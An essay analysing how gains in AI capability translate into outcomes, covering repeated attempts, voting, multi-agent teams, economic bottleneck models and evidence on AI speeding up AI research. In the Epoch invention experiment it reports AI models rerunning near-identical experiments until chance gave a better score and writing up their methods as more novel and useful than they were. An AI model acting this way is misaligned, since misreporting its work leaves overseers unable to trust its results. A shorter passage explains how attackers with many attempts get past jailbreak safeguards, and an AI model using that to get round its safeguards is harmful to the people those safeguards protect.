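When success is rare, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) depends almost entirely on k multiplied by p, the chance that each attempt succeeds. An AI that is twice as likely to succeed on each attempt therefore does about as well as a weaker one that makes twice as many attempts. A rich rival can offset a 10% higher success rate by buying about 10% more computing power.

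Extra copies don't help when the weaker system has no chance of success at all. In Vernor Vinge's example, a dog would not produce a human insight however many copies of it were thinking. On such problems, a slight improvement that raises the success rate from zero to one in 10,000 matters much more than one would expect from the table, because it makes extra copies useful.

The verifier also has to be very reliable. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, and only one answer in 1,000 is good, about half of the answers it accepts will be wrong. If it wrongly accepts one in a million, about 99.9% of the accepted answers will be right.

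*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on models that are now long out of date. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software problems from GitHub in one attempt and 56% within 250, as checked by each project's own tests. The best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, went from solving 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems in one attempt to 7.1% within 10,000. The Pythia models solved none of those problems even with 10,000 attempts.

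The extra attempts could also be cheaper than a better model. Brown and colleagues gave each model the same software tools and found that five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the GitHub problems for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. When they plotted success against the logarithm of the number of attempts, the curves for models from the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. A better model performed roughly like a weaker one given a fixed multiple of the attempts, much as the formula predicts.

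### Why the last problems take so many attempts

With 250 attempts at each GitHub problem, the DeepSeek model solved only 56% of them, because some were far harder for it than others. If it had had the same 15.9% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved about 97% of them within 20 attempts.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows why progress on a whole set of problems slows as attempts are added. For any one problem, the chance that all attempts fail drops exponentially with the number of attempts. But the easy problems are soon solved, and each further attempt has only a tiny chance of solving any of those that remain.

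If a large set of problems has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single attempt at each solves about half of them. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p, where p is a problem's success rate. That average is 1/(k + 1), so 10% remain after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If every problem had a 50% success rate instead, only 0.2% would remain after nine attempts.

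More generally, if the density of problems with a small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), the share left unsolved after k attempts at each problem eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b), which is a power law. Halving that share then takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if b is 1, four times as many if b is 1/2, and 16 times as many if b is 1/4. A large enough supply of very hard problems can thus produce steeply diminishing returns to computing power, even though more attempts raise the chance of solving each problem.

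Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed both patterns in data on mathematics problems and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past an AI model's safeguards. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because attackers jailbroke it on every harmful request within their budget of attempts. With no group of very hard requests, the average success rate rose faster than a power law. An attacker who can see at once which attempts work also has a verifier, so a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts may still fail against someone who can try thousands of variations.

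Someone with many problems to choose from can avoid much of the slowdown. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, compare two ways of spending a fixed budget of attempts. The first is to keep trying each problem until it is solved. If b is below 1, the number solved then grows more slowly than the budget, because the system eventually gets stuck on a nearly impossible problem. With b at 1/2, quadrupling the budget only doubles the number solved. The second is to move to a new problem after every failure and return to the old ones later. Meir and colleagues prove that this is the best strategy for independent attempts, and that the number solved grows in proportion to the budget as long as there are new problems to try.

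OpenAI's mathematics programme took roughly this approach in the autumn of 2026, when its model tried thousands of problems, mostly with one prompt each. The approach works well for finding many interesting theorems but is much less useful for curing a particular disease or breaking a particular cipher.

### Voting without a verifier

When no test can identify the right answer, copies can vote. Suppose each voter chooses between two answers and is right 51% of the time, independently of the others. With 10,001 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785, with juries in mind.

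Voting can also turn a slight weakness into near-certain failure. If each voter is right 49% of the time, a majority of 10,001 is right only about 2% of the time. Extra attempts with a perfect verifier do not cause this problem, because the verifier discards every wrong answer.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one only has to be the most common. It can win with 30% of the votes if no wrong answer gets more than 20%. But if a tempting wrong answer gets 35%, more votes will only make that wrong result more certain. After about a hundred votes, the leading answer to most questions is clear, and more votes rarely change it.

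Extra attempts can add little accuracy without a reliable way to pick out correct answers. In mathematics tests by Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered each problem up to 10,000 times. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose a final answer by majority vote, or with a second model trained to score answers, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. A perfect verifier would have picked a correct answer whenever there was one, which would have made accuracy with 10,000 attempts 57 percentage points higher.

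That comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability. Many competition answers are small whole numbers, so 10,000 attempts are likely to include some lucky guesses. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, answered 0.27% of these problems correctly in one attempt and 57% in 10,000, and it seems unlikely that it reached most of those answers through sound reasoning. A proof checker would reject a correct answer if its proof were faulty.

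### Copies that make the same mistakes

The 98% figure for a majority of 10,001 voters holds only if the voters err independently. Identical copies of a model have the same training and often the same misconceptions, so they tend to err together, and extra copies add little new evidence.

Statisticians can express this as an effective number of independent voters. If n voters are equally accurate and any two of them have correlation r, their average opinion varies as much as that of

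n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voters. With no correlation, n_eff is simply n. With any fixed correlation above zero, it approaches 1/r as n grows, so r = 0.1 limits it to 10 however many copies vote. Ten copies count as 5.3, a hundred as 9.2 and a thousand as 9.9.

| Correlation between voters | Effective number among 10,001 | Approximate chance that the majority is right, if each voter is right 51% of the time |
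| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,001 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 909 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 53% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in practice, yet it removes most of the benefit of 10,000 extra voters.

Copies' errors can be correlated even if the copies never communicate. If one copy fails a problem, the problem is probably hard, so the next copy is more likely to fail it too. In the earlier example of success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between two copies' results on the same problem is 1/3, which limits the effective number of independent copies to three.

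Communication between agents can make their results worse. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) is named after Max Ringelmann, who found that people pulling together on a rope each pull less hard than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave teams of up to 30 agents two multiple-choice tests and a set of word problems with numerical answers. The agents answered alone, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

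On the word problems, the variety within debating teams of Qwen2.5-7B agents levelled off at the equivalent of about 1.8 independent agents. When each agent reconsidered only its own answer, a team of 30 reached the equivalent of about six. On the multiple-choice tests, debating teams never exceeded about 1.2. Agents mostly agreed on the harder multiple-choice questions before debating, so debate had little variety to remove.

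Low variety can be harmless, since agents that all know the right answer will agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore separately measured whether agents were right and wrong on the same questions, and that measure also reached a ceiling in the main experiments. Debate helped individual agents correct themselves. But on the word problems, agents improved about as much when they read irrelevant answers to other questions, so most of the benefit probably came from being asked to think again.

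Only teams that mixed models from different developers raised the upper limit on performance. A company with a million copies of one excellent model may therefore get useful second opinions from a slightly worse model with different weaknesses. Voting worked for MAKER, the million-step system, because single agents nearly always got its simple moves right, so even somewhat correlated votes were enough.

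### When agents get in one another's way

Agents can also divide a job among themselves. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software engineering. It covered 260 combinations of model, task and team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

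A team of agents with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which could be split into separate parts. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%, on a game-planning task where each step depended on the ones before. These are relative changes, so if a single agent succeeded 30% of the time, a team that did 80.8% better would succeed 54% of the time, and a team that did 70% worse would succeed 9% of the time.

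Kim and colleagues measured a 17.2-fold amplification of errors when agents worked independently and then pooled their results, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the work. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. That threshold is a statistical pattern. Kim and colleagues' model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best type of team in 87% of new cases.

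Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same total computing budget, so each agent in a team had less computing power than an agent working alone. Their results show the effect of dividing a fixed amount of computing power among several agents, not the effect of adding more. Somebody who can run 10,000 agents, each with a full budget, doesn't face that trade-off, although adding agents still won't speed up a task whose steps have to be done in order.

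Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of the same model take turns discussing exam questions for three rounds. They report that performance improves with the first few agents and then declines. In one test on abstract algebra, a large Qwen model scored 60.78% with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. Small models did not benefit from discussion.

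The algebra scores come from 17 questions run three times, so they correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The drop from four agents to eight is only four answers, which could easily be chance. Llama-3.1-70B's drop of 27 percentage points on reasoning questions between one agent and eight is harder to dismiss. To test whether the agents were merely struggling with longer conversations, Li and colleagues added filler text to make every conversation equally long, and the scores still rose and then fell.

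Coordination also takes computing power. If every agent can talk to every other, a team of n has n(n − 1)/2 possible conversations, which is 28 for eight agents and almost 50 million for 10,000. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight, though total use kept rising as teams grew. The low per-agent figure is weak evidence that eight is the best size, because an agent can use few tokens by doing little work. Large teams probably need a hierarchy, or tasks so separate that most agents never need to communicate with each other.

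### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI used far more agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth outside force can make the equations "blow up", producing infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

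Together the agents ran for up to 880,000 hours, or about a century for a single agent. Using many agents therefore made the work much faster, provided that much of it could be done in parallel. It is harder to say how much each agent contributed. Thousands of them may have followed ideas that led nowhere, as one would expect in a search that needs only one success.

The problem was unusually well suited to such a large team because a computer could check the proofs. A proof checker is far more reliable than a vote because it accepts an argument only if every step follows from the rules. If one agent finds a valid proof, it will be accepted even if the other 9,999 share the same misconception. The agents can also try unlikely ideas freely, because a failed attempt wastes computing power but doesn't damage the result.

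Checking also lets agents build on one another's work. A long proof rests on lemmas, which are smaller results proved along the way. If nobody checked the lemmas, the risk of error would grow with each one, as it does with each step of any long task. Once the checker has accepted a lemma, any agent can use it without trusting or consulting the agent that proved it. This prevents much of the spread of errors that Kim and colleagues measured, and it spares large teams many conversations. Agents doing mathematics also never have to wait for a laboratory experiment to finish.

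The proof checker cannot choose a promising strategy, and people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians care about. A good idea can also make a huge team of agents unnecessary. Anthropic's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis using so few tokens that a single agent, writing 50 tokens a second, could produce them in a little over three days.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, and OpenAI disagree about who had the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. If Buckmaster is right, the 10,000 agents mainly showed how quickly a large team can complete a proof once somebody has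 found a promising approach, whereas OpenAI's account would mean that the agents also found the approach. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which also has a machine-checkable version and produces a blow-up with no outside force, as Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026).

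## How much of a gain on single tasks reaches a whole economy or research programme?

In most work, the effect of a gain on one task depends on what happens to all the other tasks. If an AI designs a promising drug, chemists still have to make it, doctors have to test it on patients and a regulator has to approve it. A mathematical proof is an exception, because the work is finished once a computer has checked it.

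### Two ways to model a bottleneck

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the simplest case in 1967. Suppose a fraction f of a job's time becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change. By Amdahl's law, the whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If half of a job becomes instant, the whole job goes only twice as fast. Making that half ten times as fast already achieves most of this gain, speeding up the whole job 1.82 times. Small advantages shrink too, so a system that is 10% faster at half of a job gets through the whole job about 4.8% faster.

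Amdahl's law adds up the time that tasks take, but the qualities of different tasks often multiply. The economist Michael Kremer built his 1993 O-ring model on this idea. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that the model is named after the defective seal involved in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the model, a product requires several tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and multiplying these qualities gives the product's value as a share of its maximum.

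Suppose the value of a result is the quality of each task multiplied together. If workers do ten tasks at quality 0.90, the result is worth 0.35. If they do all ten at 0.99, it is worth 0.90, so a 10% improvement on every task multiplies the value by about 2.6. For the same reason, a slightly more reliable system can finish a much longer task. But if workers do nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.50, the result is worth only 0.46.

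With one task stuck at 0.50, raising the other nine from 0.90 to 0.99 still lifts the result from 0.19 to 0.46. But even if the other nine were perfect, the result would only reach 0.50. Fixing the weak task also adds more as the others improve. Raising it from 0.50 to 0.99 adds 0.19 when the other nine are at 0.90, and 0.45 when they are at 0.99. So as a company's AI gets better at most of a job, the company has more incentive to improve the part it does badly.

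### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known estimate of how little AI might do for the economy comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, by which a cost saving on some tasks raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to those tasks' share of it. The calculation has four steps:

1. About 20% of the work in the US economy consists of tasks that AI could affect.
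2. Companies will find it profitable to use AI on about 23% of that work within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all work.
3. Early experiments suggest that AI cuts labour costs on such tasks by about 27%. Labour accounts for a little over half of their total cost, so the total falls by about 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%.

That gain is for the whole decade and works out to less than 0.07% a year. Daron Acemoglu thought even this estimate might be too high, because the experiments mostly involved tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success.

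The result depends on inputs that are multiplied together, so moderate changes to each make a large difference. If four times as much of the work became profitable to automate and the saving were twice as large, the gain would be 5.3%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices and arrived at about 0.7 percentage points a year. That is roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

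Other critics object to what the formula leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity, but his estimate uses only two: automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It excludes entirely new tasks and improvements to work that machines already do. Hulten's theorem is also most accurate for small changes, since a large change alters the shares used in the calculation. And the formula treats AI as a one-time saving that doesn't affect the pace of later inventions.

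These objections matter much less when estimating what a slightly better tool would add. If a rival's model cut costs on the same tasks by 15.1% instead of the first model's 14.4%, a 5% larger saving, productivity would rise by a further 0.03%. That gain would be too small to see in national statistics, even if the rival won most of the customers.

### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extend the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy. They treat tasks as weak links, which means production needs all of them and more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

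Suppose AI begins to do a set of tasks without limit and at no cost. If those tasks accounted for a share s of the economy beforehand, total output grows by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law with an infinite speed-up.

| Share of the economy that AI takes over | Growth in output if σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
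| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One-third | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, while Jones and Tonetti put the share of work that people could do remotely from a computer at one-third. If AI became infinitely productive at all of that remote work, output would rise by less than a fifth, assuming their preferred value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed. Output would rise further if the people whose jobs AI had taken over moved into those other tasks.

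Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The benefit came mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improved at least three percentage points a year faster. The estimate is shaky because it relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research to measure how many tasks businesses automated in each period, a method Jones and Tonetti call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what Deep Research reported, the machines' estimated advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

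Their forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If the historical pattern continues, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the second result mainly shows where the model stops applying.

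The same equations also yield a reply to the weak-links argument, which is that a bottleneck limits growth only while it lasts. Once machines can do every task, nothing in the model holds growth back. If people must always do 5% of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. In the slower forecast, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so we could not tell from several decades of steady growth whether the last weak links were permanent.

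Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take such bottlenecks. Growth forecasts also depend on when automation arrives. In the fastest scenario Jones presented in a talk, growth reached 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), responding to that talk in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts at least 30% because he or she expects automation to come sooner than Jones considers.

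Weak links limit AI's harms much less than its benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that they may slow the benefits and speed up the risks, because damaging one link in a chain can do great harm. In the O-ring model, a single task at zero reduces output to zero, however well the others are done. Someone with an AI that is superb at software but mediocre at everything else could not use it to run a financial system, but might be able to hack one.

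### Slow adoption, and who adopts quickly

A machine that can do a task affects the economy only if people let it do the task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the speed at which people, organisations and institutions change will limit AI's economic effects. Electricity took decades to transform manufacturing. Many factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained more after they redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around many small motors.

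Adoption seems likely to be slow in hospitals, courts and power stations, where mistakes can do serious harm and the rules are strict, but much less so at the companies that build AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at API list prices, 62% more than in September. These researchers understand the tools, can check much of the output themselves and don't need a regulator's permission to try new ones. AI research could therefore speed up a great deal while most of the economy hardly changed. The need for permission doesn't hold back criminals either, because they don't ask for it.

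### One percent of Google

A tiny percentage gain can still be worth a lot of money. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program and an automatic test to decide which changes to keep. It found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. For a company that spent $50 billion a year on computing, 0.7% would be worth $350 million.

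AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. Amdahl's law implies that this calculation had taken about 5% of the training time, so even making it instant would have saved no more than that.

These savings are small compared with the industry's growth. The world's AI computing power has recently grown 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it increases by 0.7% in less than three days. A 1% saving can pay for many researchers, but it doesn't put the organisation that achieves it far ahead of others.

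The second result is a small example of feedback, since AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models and made their successors cheaper to train. A loop like this becomes important only if each round produces enough improvement to make a comparable next round possible.

### When does research speed itself up?

Suppose AI does all the research needed to improve AI, and the first doubling of its ability takes 12 months. The better AI then does more research per month, but the next doubling probably also takes more research, because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Progress accelerates if each doubling increases the research done per month by a larger factor than it increases the research needed for the next doubling.

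| Research per month after each doubling | Research needed for the next doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times as much | 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 times as much | 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8, 23.4 |
| 1.41 times as much | 1.5 times as much | 12, 12.7, 13.5, 14.3 |

The last row assumes that progress depends equally on researchers' ability and on computing power for experiments, and that computing power is fixed and so becomes a bottleneck. Doubling the researchers' ability might then raise useful research by only 41%. Discoveries get harder at the same rate as in the first row, but progress slows down instead of speeding up. Ramez Naam's converging series of ever-better minds is a severe case of the same condition, with each doubling of ability making the next one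 four times as hard.

Nobody knows the real values of these factors. They may also change, so a process that accelerates for three doublings might slow down at the fourth.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most detailed evidence on AI's contribution to AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the study, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

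The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

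METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic's agreement with METR let it remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including an analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

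The missing analysis would be the most useful for judging whether the acceleration can continue. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on a related point, saying that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The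 result also went against expectations. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This estimate came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. It may also include extra work that would not have been worth doing by hand.

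Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain for individuals could be compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the whole goes twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI doing the same 55% would make the whole only 2.2 times as fast. If the employees exaggerated and the true gain is fourfold, AI must be helping with two-thirds of the work for the company to double its speed, and the ceiling is three times. Either way, most further acceleration would require AI to take on kinds of work it doesn't yet do well.

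The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of progress for similar reasons. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output does not mean eight times as much research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each useful program also requires a fixed amount of thinking and planning. Faster coding could then at most double the number of useful programs. If these researchers now write eight times as much code, much of the extra code must be worth less than what they wrote before.

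OpenAI got closer to the value of the tools by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's staff and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its staff, the first answer would mean that the agents raise output by about two-thirds. The second would mean about 43% if output were proportional to computing power. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but both figures are much closer to METR's estimate than to 12.

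### When researchers ask AI to invent something

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether AI can produce a new idea by itself. Two AI models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human-designed method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two AI models each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

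OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. A more generous reading gives 35% but ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were. Someone had to check every result, which cancels part of the benefit of using AI for research.

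Newer models that already knew about the human method also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The models had the right idea but had trouble carrying it out and recognising that it was worth pursuing.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested longer, less well-defined work. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, $3,000 of model use per paper and additional money for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results on a six-point scale. One agent's paper scored 2 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

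The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to hit errors they could not resolve. Their judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, inadequate tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

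AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions, although the papers needed better experiments or a new approach. The reviewers' overlap with the experts might suggest that AI could verify research, but they judged only bad papers, so nobody knows whether they would recognise a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the world slowly, co-wrote the study. Still, the reviews were clearly negative, and a second run on one of the questions, with a different model and different software, failed in much the same ways. The outcome resembles the O-ring model, in that poor judgement reduced the value of excellent engineering.

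### How fast progress and weak invention fit together

These results do not contradict METR's, because AI can speed up a company's progress without inventing anything. Suppose a laboratory's researchers think of 15 promising ideas a month but can test only 10, and have a backlog of 50. If AI lets them test 20 a month, progress doubles at once. After ten months the backlog runs out, and the laboratory can test only the 15 new ideas that arrive each month. The speed-up then falls from 2 times to 1.5 times, unless AI also helps to produce good ideas.

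Many improvements don't need a new idea. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that made part of the protein-folding program AlphaFold run more than 15% faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the task said the system's strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed. By contrast, people came up with Muon, a new way of adjusting a neural network during training, which cut the training time in a public speed competition by 21%. Well-specified tasks favour improvements that don't need a new idea, since an AI can try thousands of small changes and use an automatic test to find which ones helped.

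METR's headline estimate covers only tasks with checkable answers. A training method that improves models on such tasks will quickly raise their benchmark scores but may do little to help them choose a research question. The studies also used different systems. Anthropic's staff work with unreleased models that are stronger than those in the invention experiments. METR was told that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

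So the condition for sustained acceleration is still unproven. A single doubling of pace shows that AI can considerably raise a research programme's output, but not that the next improvement will raise it by as much again. Better evidence would come from tracking which parts of the work people still have to do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* makes a start by dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. If research works like the O-ring model, the lowest ratings are the most informative.

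OpenAI's staff have already noticed a change in one part of research, coming up with ideas. The researchers responsible for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). One researcher said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Another employee had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

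## Does an unpredictable world limit what better judgement can gain?

An AI agent that rewrites a program can find out within minutes whether the new version runs faster. A chief executive who takes a company into a new market may wait five years to learn whether the move worked, and by then wars, inventions and competitors will have affected the result too. If luck decides most of the outcome, slightly better judgement can't add much, however often the executive uses it.

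### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

In 2022, Barak and Edelman argued that better information processing helps less the further ahead a decision-maker must look. Sophisticated forecasting methods beat simple ones by a wide margin over short periods, but errors grow with time until the best method does no better than a rule of thumb, such as expecting average weather for the time of year. Skill also adds little on very easy questions. Barak and Edelman quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are neither obvious nor impenetrable.

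Barak and Edelman expect the same pattern in jobs. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can judge a ten-year strategy with confidence until a company has carried it out. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against an all-AI firm. Both have excellent engineering, so the all-AI firm can pull ahead only through better strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to help least. They add that real companies and countries don't choose their leaders from the very top scorers on ability tests.

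A board of directors might also refuse to follow an AI's long-term plan. An AI can easily explain that selling a product at a loss will win market share, but it might propose the equivalent of a queen sacrifice in chess, which only an enormous tree of possible moves and replies can justify. A chess program can rely on such a tree because the rules fix every possible reply, whereas a business rival can do something the tree doesn't include.

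Long-term strategy may be hard to learn, too. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, 35% of attempts get through ten steps but only 0.5% get through 50, so the system rarely receives a reward to learn from on long tasks. Today's agents finish much longer software tasks than someone relying on this argument in 2022 might have expected. But developers can restart a software task from the same point as often as they like, which isn't possible with five years of running a company.

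A reader commenting on the essay correctly objects that an argument about typical strategies doesn't rule out danger, because an AI needs only one long-range strategy that people can't match. However, unpredictability would also make it hard for the AI to know beforehand which strategy that is.

### Why better forecasts buy so little extra time

Barak and Edelman compare the world to a chaotic system, one in which tiny differences at the start grow into large differences later. Suppose a forecast begins with an error E and the error doubles every D days. If the forecast is useful until its error reaches some maximum M, it stays useful for

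T = D × log₂(M / E)

days. Halving the initial error adds exactly one doubling time, however good the forecast already was.

| Initial error, as a share of the largest useful error | Length of useful forecast if errors double every two days |
| --- | --- |
| 1/4 | 4 days |
| 1/8 | 6 days |
| 1/16 | 8 days |
| 1/1,024 | 20 days |

A forecaster whose initial error is 10% smaller than a rival's can predict only about seven hours further ahead. By contrast, halving an agent's error rate at each step can double the length of the tasks it finishes.

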